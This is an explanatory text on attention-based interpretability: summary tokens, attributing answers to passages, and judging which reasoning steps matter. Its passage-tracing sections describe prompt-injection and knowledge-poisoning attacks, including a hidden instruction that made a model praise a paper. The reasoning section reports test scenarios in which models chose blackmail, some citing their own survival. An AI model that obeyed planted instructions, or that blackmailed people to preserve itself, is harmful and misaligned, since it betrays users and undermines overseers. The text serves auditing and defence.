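Deleting a summary token can also make it look less important than it is. When a comma is missing, the model may store the same information at the next word, as GPT-2 did at "movie". Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the text intact and changing only the comma's value vector.

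### Models that depend on punctuation and models that do not

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) also left the text intact in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) on short logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave a few facts and rules, for example that Harry is tall and that tall people are round, and the model had to decide whether a statement such as "Harry is round" was true, false or unknown. The models answered at most 45% of the puzzles correctly before fine-tuning and 93 to 96% afterwards.

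To test whether punctuation was necessary, Chauhan and colleagues set the vectors at all periods and the question mark to zero in one layer and ran the rest of the model. If accuracy fell sharply, they called punctuation necessary in that layer. To test whether punctuation was sufficient, they kept these vectors and set all the others to zero. If accuracy stayed high, the punctuation vectors contained everything the model still needed.

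| Model | Layers where periods and question mark were sufficient | Layers where they were both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | the last five | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | the first and the last | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma-2 | three of the later layers | none |

The result for GPT-2 is less surprising because the question mark is also the last token of the prompt. A language model normally computes its answer at the last position, so the necessary information has to be there in the late layers, whatever the token is. The question mark was sufficient in all five layers, even without the periods.

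The first of these layers provides better evidence of storage, because the periods alone were sufficient there too. When the vectors at all other positions, including the question mark, were set to zero, the model could answer only from what it had stored at the periods. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that the information moves from the periods to the question mark around this layer.

Their results for GPT-2's fifth layer show how hard it is to interpret the effects of setting vectors to zero. The question mark alone was sufficient in that layer, so it held all the necessary information. Yet accuracy dropped when they set only the periods to zero and left the question mark and all the words unchanged, so missing information cannot explain the drop. When they also set most of the words to zero, accuracy recovered, and the more words they restored, the lower it fell. Chauhan and colleagues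 suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. Perhaps the periods had absorbed attention that otherwise goes to these words, in which case the model needed the periods as attention sinks rather than as summaries.

Replacing vectors avoids some of these problems. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at a text's first period, such as the one after "Dave is nice", with the vector at the first period of another text, such as the one after "Ben is purple". Then they asked whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek-Coder's fifth layer, the model answered according to the other text in about 60% of cases, compared with about 20% in the layers before and after. Replacing the vectors at the sentence's words lost much of its effect in the same layer, as one would expect if their content had just moved to the period. GPT-2 showed a similar peak. In Gemma-2, replacing the period's vector had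 almost no effect in any layer.

Chauhan and colleagues speculate that models with short context windows (the amount of text they can process at once) have to compress information earlier. They rank GPT-2's window as the shortest, followed by DeepSeek-Coder's and then Gemma-2's. But they list DeepSeek-Coder's window as 16,000 tokens and Gemma-2's as only 8,000, so DeepSeek-Coder had the longest window without being the model that depended least on punctuation. Fine-tuning may also have played a part. Chauhan and colleagues adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters but made only small, restricted updates to the other two models, so GPT-2 was freer to develop a dependence on punctuation that suited these puzzles.

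Results from Gemma models illustrate the difference between storing information and using it. In Gemma-2-9B, periods activate half of the known features, but the smaller Gemma-2 solves logic puzzles without depending on its periods. The models differ in size and the puzzles are artificial, but finding a vector that holds a lot of information at a period is not enough to conclude that the answer depends on it.

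McCoy and colleagues found further evidence against a general reliance on summary tokens in GPT-OSS-20b, a model from OpenAI. They edited the model's vectors and observed its answers, without using a second network. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, for example, they edited the vectors for the 3 so that the model calculated with 8 and answered −34 instead of −14. Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar tasks, the edits changed the answer as intended in 90% of cases on average.

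These edits normally covered every position that might hold information about the changed word. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors at the word's own position, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a different role, such as making "clever" describe the spy instead of the poet, worked much less often. In these tasks, GPT-OSS therefore took a word's identity mostly from the word's own position, while information about how the words fit together was spread over many positions.

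This need not conflict with the party stories. A person's attitude to parties is a single fact that a model can easily store at a comma, whereas turning a sentence into the passive requires all of its exact words. McCoy's prompts were also short, and Tigges and colleagues found that summaries matter more at greater distances. So a label in a heatmap may be more reliable when the task requires exact words than when it requires an overall judgement, but so far this is a guess based on different models and tasks.

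### Directing more attention to function tokens

If attention to function tokens were what makes them useful, more of it should help a model use its context. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in four models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3.2. They counted articles, ten common prepositions and punctuation marks as function tokens. In every head and layer, they added a constant δ to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax. If a function token has a weight a, and all function tokens together hold a share p of the head's attention, the new weight is

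a′ = a exp(δ) / (1 + (exp(δ) − 1) p).

For δ = 2, the largest value tested, exp(δ) is 7.39. If a comma is the only function token, a weight of 0.05 on it rises to 0.28. A weight of 0.9 rises only to 0.985, because little attention is left to take from other tokens. In a head dominated by a sink, a comma's weight of 0.001 rises sevenfold but stays below 0.01.

Dangal and Shakya checked that the intervention worked. With δ = 2, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24%. But the added attention brought no consistent benefit. The table shows the percentage-point change in their score for how well a model retains context. Positive numbers are improvements.

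| Model | Random seeds | Effect of more attention to function tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.8 at 15 tokens, −1.5 at 40 tokens, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harmful, at worst −5.0 at 10 tokens |

The evidence of harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B is preliminary because it comes from two seeds. The worst result also came from the smallest constant, δ = 0.1, which multiplies the relative weight of function tokens by only 1.1. This is odd because a real effect of redirecting attention should normally grow with the amount redirected.

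In a separate experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted extra commas into Wikipedia text where they expected clause boundaries, then measured how well models predicted a later word. As a control, they inserted the same number of random content words at random places. At a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability GPT-2 gave the correct word by 0.007, and the random words lowered it by 0.029. The commas therefore made the prediction worse, but only about a quarter as much as the random words did.

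In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the probabilities were too small to interpret, so Dangal and Shakya used the correct word's rank in the vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. At a distance of 50 tokens, the commas improved the rank by 3,294 places on average, and the random words by 280. Their significance test for this model compares the commas with no change, not with the random words.

These controls don't isolate the effect of a comma. A random word in the middle of a sentence is probably more confusing than an extra comma, wherever the comma goes. Commas inserted every 10 or 20 tokens worked less well, which suggests that position matters. However, Dangal and Shakya's rule for finding clause boundaries is crude. It puts a comma wherever one content word directly follows another, which would also separate an adjective from its noun.

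They offer one explanation for both results. Inserting a comma adds a position where the model computes a new vector from the text so far, while increasing attention only makes heads draw more from positions whose content is already fixed. On this view, function tokens are useful because of what the model computes and stores at their positions, which attention weights do not measure. This fits the party stories, in which Tigges and colleagues changed the answer by replacing the commas' content while keeping all the attention weights the same.

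But Dangal and Shakya changed the attention in every layer, so the experiment did not hold the content of the summary tokens fixed. The added constant also applied when the model computed a comma's own representation, which therefore drew more from other function tokens and less from words such as "loves" and "hates". The intervention may therefore have made later positions draw more on the summaries while reducing the information stored in them. If these two effects cancelled out, the intervention would appear to have no effect.

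In a third experiment, which tested punctuation directly, Dangal and Shakya replaced all punctuation marks in the text before a target word with line breaks, then compared this with replacing an equal number of content words. Replacing punctuation did more damage than replacing content words at one of 21 distances in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and at none of the 20 distances in GPT-2 or the 21 in OPT-1.3B. In OPT-1.3B, prepositions mattered more than content words at 16 of 21 distances, so the important function tokens in that model were words rather than punctuation. The comparison may underestimate the effect of punctuation, however, because a line break can also serve as a summary token. The line break is one of the ten frequent tokens that activate most of the features in Gemma-2-9B.

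All the models in these experiments have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions. Dangal and Shakya also measured the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, where summaries should matter most, sinks may have absorbed so much of the attention that the added constant hardly changed what the heads received. A more conclusive test would add the constant only at the final token, to leave the summaries unchanged, and would confirm that attention increases at the same distances where the benefit is measured.

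## Whether attention can identify the passage behind an answer

Auditors often ask about passages instead of single words. They may need to know which of fifty retrieved documents a chatbot's answer came from, or which instruction in the text made the model behave as it did. Attention could be more reliable for identifying passages than for identifying words. If a model moves information from "loves" to the next comma, the heatmap marks the wrong token but still the right passage.

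### Averaging attention over a passage

The simplest way to get one attention score per passage is to average the weights over all heads, layers, passage tokens and answer tokens:

score(C) = Σ a / (|C| · |Y| · L · H).

Here |C| and |Y| are the numbers of tokens in the passage and the answer, L is the number of layers and H is the number of heads per layer. The sum runs over every attention weight from an answer token to a passage token. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in total, so for a passage of 100 tokens and an answer of 20, the score averages about two million weights.

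Most of these weights come from heads that retrieved nothing for the answer. Suppose a text has 100 passages of equal length, and each head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink and spreads the rest evenly. Each passage then gets 0.002. If one head instead gives half of its attention to the passage with the answer, that passage's average weight across heads rises by only about 0.0005. If the other heads give recent text 25% more attention, an irrelevant passage near the end gets as high an average.

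In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) observed that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as periods. They suspect that these are summary tokens and that the weights on other tokens are noisier. Averaging the weights over the whole passage can therefore hide a strong signal. If five tokens have a weight of 0.01 and the other 95 have 0.0001, the average is about 0.0006, the same as if every token had a weight of 0.0006.

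Repeated evidence dilutes attention further. If m tokens have identical keys, a head must give them equal weights, so none can get more than 1/m. Wang and colleagues prove a more general limit on the largest weight among m tokens:

a_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) exp(−‖q‖ √(2mλ/d))),

where q is the query, d is the number of entries in a key, and λ measures how much the keys differ. For λ = 0, the limit is 1/m. When the keys differ a lot, the limit approaches 1 and says little. To test the idea, the researchers added false passages that all supported the same answer and removed as many genuine ones, so that the length stayed the same. The largest weight on a token in the false passages fell as their number grew.

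### Where plain attention does well

Despite these problems, averaged attention has done well in some recent comparisons. Jantsch and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by having the model complete well-known facts, answer questions from a paragraph (SQuAD) and judge film reviews (IMDb). They zeroed the vectors of the tokens each method ranked highest and measured the probability of the correct answer, then measured it again with only those tokens kept and the rest zeroed. The score is the second probability minus the first, summarised over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

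| Method | Known facts | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, average of all layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Layer-wise target propagation, the researchers' own method, did best on all three tasks. It takes the vector that represents the answer token and passes it backwards through the layers, holding the model's activations fixed. Each input token's score is the dot product of its vector with the result. Unlike an attention average, this method includes the value vectors and the feed-forward layers.

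One of the two simple attention scores came second on every task. The average over all layers nearly matched the best method on SQuAD, where the answer usually depends on one short stretch of text, but was far behind on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Rollout did worse than a random ranking on known facts. It also came last of ten methods on all four models in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), but that result deserves little weight because the paper reports scores of up to 5.1 on a measure that cannot exceed 1 by definition.

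Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an earlier test was unfair to attention. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method with higher scores keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17. The random scores then appeared to preserve the model's output better, at 0.132 compared with 0.052 for attention.

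Huang and Chan raise all the scores of a method to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the words:

(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π.

Scores of 0.81 and 0.01, for example, keep 41% of the words on average. With α = ½, they become 0.9 and 0.1 and keep 50%. Under this corrected test, last-layer attention preserved the output of Llama-3.1-70B better than the other seven methods, averaging 0.619 against 0.510 for random scores. When the test removed the important words instead, attention came a close second, with 0.416 against 0.420.

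Huang and Chan also deleted words in order of importance from texts given to two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured how often the prediction changed. They averaged this rate over 20 steps, each removing another 5% of the tokens. A higher average means a better ranking of the words' importance.

| Model and ranking | Full film reviews (IMDb) | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | BoolQ |
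|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| Llama, input × gradient | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| Llama, random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |
| Mistral, attention | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| Mistral, input × gradient | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.302 |
| Mistral, random | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |

Attention beat the gradient method on both kinds of film review but lost to it on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. In Llama, it ranked the words of BoolQ passages hardly better than chance. The task therefore matters at least as much as the method. Attention was also faster, taking 0.3 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 6.5 seconds for integrated gradients and 45 seconds for a method that removes each token's value vector in turn.

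### When the right passage is known

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) judged the methods without deletion. They gave models passages that contradict what the models had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara" instead of "Newport", it took the answer from the passage. If a second passage names Calgary, the answer also shows which passage the model used.

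The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. They scored each method by the reciprocal of the rank it gave the answer word in the passage, so first place scored 1 and second place scored 0.5. With two conflicting passages, integrated gradients averaged 0.436, while attention from one influential head in the last layer averaged 0.162.

The best method, MechLight, also uses the attention of a single head, but it searches all layers for the right one. Let r be what a head adds to the residual stream at the last position, and let u₁ and u₂ be the vectors that represent the two competing answers. MechLight selects the head with the largest value of

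r · u₁ − r · u₂,

where u₁ belongs to the answer the model gave. It then displays that head's attention weights. Its average was 0.526, so choosing a better head more than tripled the score of last-layer attention.

The test suits MechLight well because the models copied their answers from the passages, and a head that copies a word normally attends to it. MechLight might do worse when a model has to infer its answer. An auditor also has to name the competing answer, which is easy when the choice is between Ankara and Calgary but not when the output is a summary.

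Finding the answer word is also easier than working out which passage the model used. Sun and colleagues tried to predict the passage from the five highest scores in each one. MechLight's scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty and those from word deletion removed 17.9%, so even the best method left about three quarters of it. In long texts, both attention methods tended to favour the first passage, while deletion and integrated gradients tended to favour the second, even after the researchers swapped the passages. An auditor who sees attention favour an early document should therefore move that document to the end and check whether attention still favours it.

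### How AttnTrace improves the average

AttnTrace is the strongest case so far for using attention to find the passage behind an answer. Wang and colleagues designed it to trace attacks in which someone plants text that makes a model give a chosen answer. It still averages attention over heads, layers and answer tokens, but makes two changes.

First, it scores a passage by its five most-attended tokens instead of all of them. In the earlier example, the passage with five strongly attended tokens then scores 0.01 and the evenly attended one scores 0.0006. This also makes attention on punctuation useful, because a period that has gathered the content of a sentence now counts towards its passage's score instead of being averaged away.

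Second, AttnTrace runs the model on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the scores. If the text contains five copies of a planted instruction, a selection contains two on average, so attention is split among fewer copies.

Removing other text can help because attention is combined across heads. Within one head, the removal doesn't change the ratio between two remaining weights unless the underlying vectors change. But suppose one head divides 0.9 of its attention among copies of the passage behind the answer, while another always gives 0.2 to a passage that doesn't affect the answer and the rest to an attention sink. With five copies, each gets 0.18 from the first head and averages 0.09 over both, less than the other passage's 0.10. With two copies, each averages 0.225, more than the other passage.

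Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with two kinds of attack. In one, they inserted the same instruction five times into texts averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words, then divided the texts into 100-word passages. In the other, they added five passages with false information to a database, from which the system retrieved 50 passages per question. Each method selected five passages, and the table shows the share that contained planted text, as a range across three datasets for each attack.

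| Method | Planted instructions | Planted false information | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention average | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.7–3.3 |
| Attention with learned head weights (AT2) | 0.86–0.95 | 0.60–0.66 | 1.1–4.0 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 | 5.8–44 |
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 | 1.1–11 |
| Delete one passage at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–464 |
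| Test each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.74–0.87 | 1.8–5.4 |
| Shapley values, estimated | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 | 108–1,043 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–648 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–645 |

ContextCite deletes random sets of passages and fits a simple model to the results. TracLLM searches for the responsible passages by combining several deletion methods. AttnTrace was at least as accurate as both and usually more than ten times faster. AT2 uses other data to learn which attention heads to trust. It was better than plain attention at tracing planted instructions but worse at tracing false information, which suggests that the useful heads differ between tasks.

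AttnTrace was only slightly more accurate at finding planted instructions than the simplest alternative, which is to give the model one passage at a time and measure the probability of the suspicious answer. That alternative took about 5 seconds. AttnTrace was clearly better at finding false information. Planted text is easier to find than ordinary evidence because it was written to determine the answer, so high accuracy here doesn't show that AttnTrace could identify which of several genuine reports a summary relied on most.

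### What deletion tests miss

Deleting one passage at a time did badly because the evidence was repeated. When an instruction appears five times, each copy scores near zero because deleting it leaves the other four, and "fire" and "smoke" scored near zero in the earlier example too. Auditors who judge attention by this test would conclude that attention to those copies was misleading, even though the copies together caused the answer.

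Testing each passage alone solves this problem but fails when the answer needs two passages. Wang and colleagues planted a false claim from an entertainment magazine in one passage and an instruction to trust that magazine in another, so neither passage alone should be enough to produce the false answer. AttnTrace included 99% of the planted passages among its five selections and took 9 seconds, while TracLLM found 91% in 150 seconds.

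A deletion score also depends on what replaces the missing text. Sun and colleagues put a padding token in each word's place, Jantsch and colleagues used vectors of zeros, and other researchers cut the text out. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood there. Their score for a token is

A = ln [P(answer | full prompt) / Σᵥ P(answer | prompt with v) P(v | rest of the prompt)],

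where v runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a contract says that payment is due within 30 days, and a model gives the answer "30 days" a probability of 0.9. If the rest of the contract makes "30" 50% likely at that point, and replacing it with the alternatives lowers the answer's probability to 0.05, the sum is 0.475 and the score is about 0.64. If the contract repeats the deadline elsewhere, "30" may become 99% likely, and the score drops to about 0.01. This method avoids the gap that deletion leaves in the sentence, but it still misses duplicated evidence.

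Deleting words can also produce text unlike what a model was trained on. Huang and Chan divide the effect of removing important words by the effect of setting the whole text to zero. On BoolQ, one of their two smaller models had an average ratio above 1.5 for every method, including random scores. Removing some of the text thus appeared to affect the model more than removing all of it, although texts for which full removal had little effect may have inflated the average. Most methods preserved the output better than random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words.

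Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their zero vectors carry the same risk, so they compared their method's scores for attention heads with scores from activation patching, which uses vectors from real texts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.80 over 1,024 heads. This supports the method's scores for heads, but it doesn't validate deleting input tokens, which the comparison with attention relies on.

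Removing a word also changes where the model attends afterwards. To separate the two effects, Huang and Chan repeated their test with every attention weight frozen at its original value, so that only the content of the words changed. Several methods then consistently did better than raw attention. Evidently, the content of some words with high attention weights had little effect.

Good results on a deletion test don't guarantee that a method finds the source of an answer. Sun and colleagues were surprised that integrated gradients and last-layer attention scored high on such tests but revealed little about whether a model had answered from a passage or from memory.

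Deletion is still the best way to check a specific suspicion, provided that the auditor removes all the suspected passages together. Wang and colleagues did this after planting an instruction three times. The attack succeeded in 77% of cases before the deletion, and in 1% after they deleted the five passages ranked highest by AttnTrace, which uses attention. Deleting all five together avoided the problem that any copy left in the text could still trigger the attack.

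### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Companies often withhold a model's attention weights, but an auditor can give the model's input and answer to an open model and inspect that model's attention instead. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers from GPT-5 this way. They found 92% of the passages with planted instructions, about the same as for Llama's own answers. When they removed the selected passages, the attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 60% to zero. In another trial, GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review of a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. The passage with that instruction came first in Llama's ranking.

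A planted command is likely to influence many models in the same way. In June 2026, researchers at Meta examined whether open models can also explain closed ones on ordinary questions. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For a yes-or-no question, they computed the log-odds

ℓ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no),

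which needs only the probabilities that some companies provide with each answer. The effect of a sentence is the change in ℓ when they delete it. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, ℓ falls from 2.20 to 0.41, an effect of 1.79.

They then measured how well one model's values predict another's with r², the share of variation that a straight-line relationship explains. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models for BoolQ. The last two rows show how well attention in an open model predicts deletion effects in any model. The other attention figures cover only open models.

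| What they compared | By sentence | By word |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (log-odds) | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Deletion effects | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.816 |
| Average attention and deletion effects | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Rollout and deletion effects | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Models that gave similar answers often depended on different parts of the text. Agreement between models was moderate on the effects of deleting sentences and low on the effects of deleting single words. Random variation doesn't explain the sentence result, since repeated measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913, while shuffled effects gave 0.175. Answers agreed more than deletion effects partly because any two models that separate true from false statements will give similar answers. Among questions whose correct answer is "no", agreement was about the same for answers (0.407)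 and deletion effects (0.429).

The attention results are the most misleading for an auditor. Attention predicted almost nothing about which deletions would change an answer, but open models attended to nearly the same places, so an auditor who compared several of them might take the consistent heatmaps as confirmation. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attended much like the larger ones although its answers agreed poorly with theirs. Much of the agreement in attention may come from shared patterns, such as attending to the start of a text. Rollout and average attention were nearly unrelated even within the same models, with an r² of at most 0.054.

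An r² of 0.002 probably understates what attention can reveal. Attention weights are never negative, but a deletion can move the log-odds in either direction, so even a perfect measure of an effect's size would correlate poorly with its signed value. Chlenski and colleagues also included the instructions and the question, which may attract attention regardless of the answer. Restricting the comparison to sentences in the passage raised r² from 0.108 to 0.425 for another internal measure, the size of the change in a model's last vector. BoolQ is also the task on which attention did worst in Huang and Chan's deletion test. But on the study's three other benchmarks, the median agreement between attention and deletion effects was no higher than about 0.05.

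Deleting each sentence and measuring how an open model's answer changes is a better guide, especially when one sentence matters much more than the others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B this way to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for choosing at random. In the other prompts, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't predict which guesses would be right for GPT-4o.

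An auditor can check a substitute model by deleting the same sentences from its input and the closed model's input and comparing the effects. This requires answer probabilities, which outsiders can't obtain for the Claude and GPT-5 families, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave those models out. For those models, the auditor can still delete the suspected passages and see whether the answer changes, though this misses shifts in probability too small to change the answer.

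## What attention shows about a model's reasoning steps

Many language models write out their reasoning in a trace before they answer. An auditor reading the trace wants to know whether a particular step influenced the answer. For example, a credit model may write that an applicant's income is unstable and then reject the application, although it would have done so without that sentence. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that only a small subset of steps in mathematical reasoning affected the answer, and that these were often mixed in with steps that had almost no effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found most steps unimportant. The decisive computation may also happen outside the trace. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems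 without visible reasoning.

A reasoning step is harder to test than a passage in the prompt, because the model wrote it. Models usually choose each token at random according to their predicted probabilities, so a second run may contain different steps. If an auditor removes a step, the model may write it again later. A step can also affect the answer by changing what the model writes next, even if the answer never attends to the step itself.

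### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared attention with two kinds of intervention on reasoning traces. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers and 40 attention heads per layer, and repeated part of the work on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They selected ten difficult mathematics problems that the Qwen model solved in 25 to 75% of attempts, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

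For each head, they averaged the attention weights between all tokens of one sentence and all tokens of another. With whole sentences as units, attention to a summary token at the end of a sentence counts towards the right sentence. A sentence's score is the average attention it receives from later sentences at least four away. To find heads that concentrate on a few sentences, they computed the kurtosis of each head's scores x:

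kurtosis = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴.

The fourth power makes the kurtosis large when a few scores lie far from the rest. If one sentence in 100 has a high score and the other 99 share the same low score, the kurtosis is about 98. With five high-scoring sentences it is about 18, and with fifty it is 1. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

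These heads were fairly consistent. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads. But the average was 0.45 for randomly selected heads, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

Kurtosis doesn't depend on the size of the scores. A head that gives 0.99 of its attention to a sink in the prompt can still qualify as a receiver head because of how it distributes the remaining 0.01. Bogdan and colleagues therefore tested whether the model relies on these heads. With all 1,920 heads, it succeeded in 64.1% of attempts at 32 problems. This fell to 48.8% when they removed 256 receiver heads, and to 52.7% when they instead removed as many other heads from the same layers. The uncertainty was almost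 10 points either way. The difference was significant only when they removed 512 heads, over a quarter of the total. The model then succeeded in 27.7% of attempts without the receiver heads and 37.3% without the other heads.

### Resampling a sentence

To measure what a sentence does to the answer, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue the trace 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second case the model writes a new sentence in its place. They kept only the replacements whose meaning differed from the original, judged by the similarity of vectors from a separate language model. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers,

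importance = Σ p₀(a) ln [p₀(a) / p₁(a)],

where p₁(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a with the original sentence and p₀(a) is the share with a different one.

In one problem from Bogdan and colleagues, a model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits but the leading zero of the first (0110) doesn't count. The model is on course to answer 20 until sentence 13 of its trace (counting from zero), where it proposes converting the number to decimal first. That sentence had the highest importance in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues print five replacements for it. In two of them, the model also set out to convert the whole number, and these led to the correct answer. The other three did not.

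Suppose that 90% of runs end in 19 with such a sentence and 20% without it. The importance is then

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 1.36,

and it would be 0 if both percentages were equal.

Earlier researchers often interrupted the trace after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. That test doesn't detect the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because at that point the model has planned the conversion but not done it. The interruption test gave the highest scores to calculations, while resampling gave them to plans and expressions of doubt. A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still score low on resampling, because the model would have done it anyway once it had the plan.

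Resampling can miss a sentence's effect when the model restates the removed idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer returned, and counted the attempts. They applied the method to traces in which four reasoning models decide to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Some traces include sentences in which the model puts its own survival first. These sentences disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence changed the distribution of decisions by only 0.001 to 0.003 on the same divergence measure, even though an auditor would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

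Macar and colleagues also warn against testing a step by writing a substitute by hand. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the models generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit the context.

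### How well attention predicts a step's effect

To compare resampling with attention, Bogdan and colleagues also measured each sentence's effect on later sentences. They calculated how much more often the model writes something similar to a given later sentence when the earlier one is present. For example, in a problem about page numbers, the probability of a remark that a difference seems large was 0.24 higher when an earlier sentence stated that the difference is 89. For each sentence, they averaged the size of its effects on all sentences more than four sentences later and compared this average with the attention the sentence received from the 64 strongest receiver heads.

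Sentences that receive more attention tend to have larger effects, so attention carries some information about which steps matter. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.22 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.30) and was positive in 18 of the 20 traces.

The correlation is too weak to rank individual steps. If both measures followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that ranking by attention would put two random sentences in the right order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a trace of 144 sentences, the 14 with the most attention would include two or three of the 14 with the largest effects, while a random 14 would include one or two.

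The figure also concerns effects on later sentences, not on the final answer. An auditor who uses attention to find the steps that affect the answer can pick the wrong kind. Receiver heads gave high attention to sentences in which the model checks its work, as well as to plans and expressions of doubt. But when Bogdan and colleagues resampled the checking sentences, they found relatively little effect on the answer.

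Two features of the experiment make the true relationship uncertain. Resampling is noisy, particularly when fewer than ten of the replacements differ in meaning, and noise lowers a correlation. A sentence's position also affects its attention score. When a sentence comes later, attention is divided among more text, but the sentence is also closer to those that attend to it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidates their results, but their only correction for it was to leave out close neighbours.

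Attention may identify important reasoning steps better when researchers choose the heads differently. *ATTNPO* (2026) used traces whose steps were already labelled essential or redundant. It scored each head by the share of essential–redundant pairs in which the essential step received more attention while the model wrote its final solution. Some heads, mainly in the middle and later layers, focused on essential steps. When the researchers took traces that had led to correct answers and removed the 30% of steps with the highest attention scores, the model solved fewer problems. Removing the lowest 30% made little difference. This is good evidence that attention can help shorten a trace, but weaker evidence about any single step, because the test removed many steps at once. An auditor would also need labelled traces to find the right heads.

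### Blocking attention to a sentence

Reading attention changes nothing in the model, so it can only show that two things occur together. Bogdan and colleagues also intervened on attention. They kept the text of the trace fixed and stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer. They then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed at each later token and averaged the changes over each later sentence, which produced a table of links between pairs of sentences.

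In the trace about binary digits, the strongest links between sentences followed the argument. The sentence where the model decides to recheck the answer 20 was linked to one that restates the new result, 19, and to a much later one that attributes the difference to leading zeros. The sentence that completes the decimal conversion was linked to the ones that recheck it. However, this is only one trace, and a reader would expect the links that stand out.

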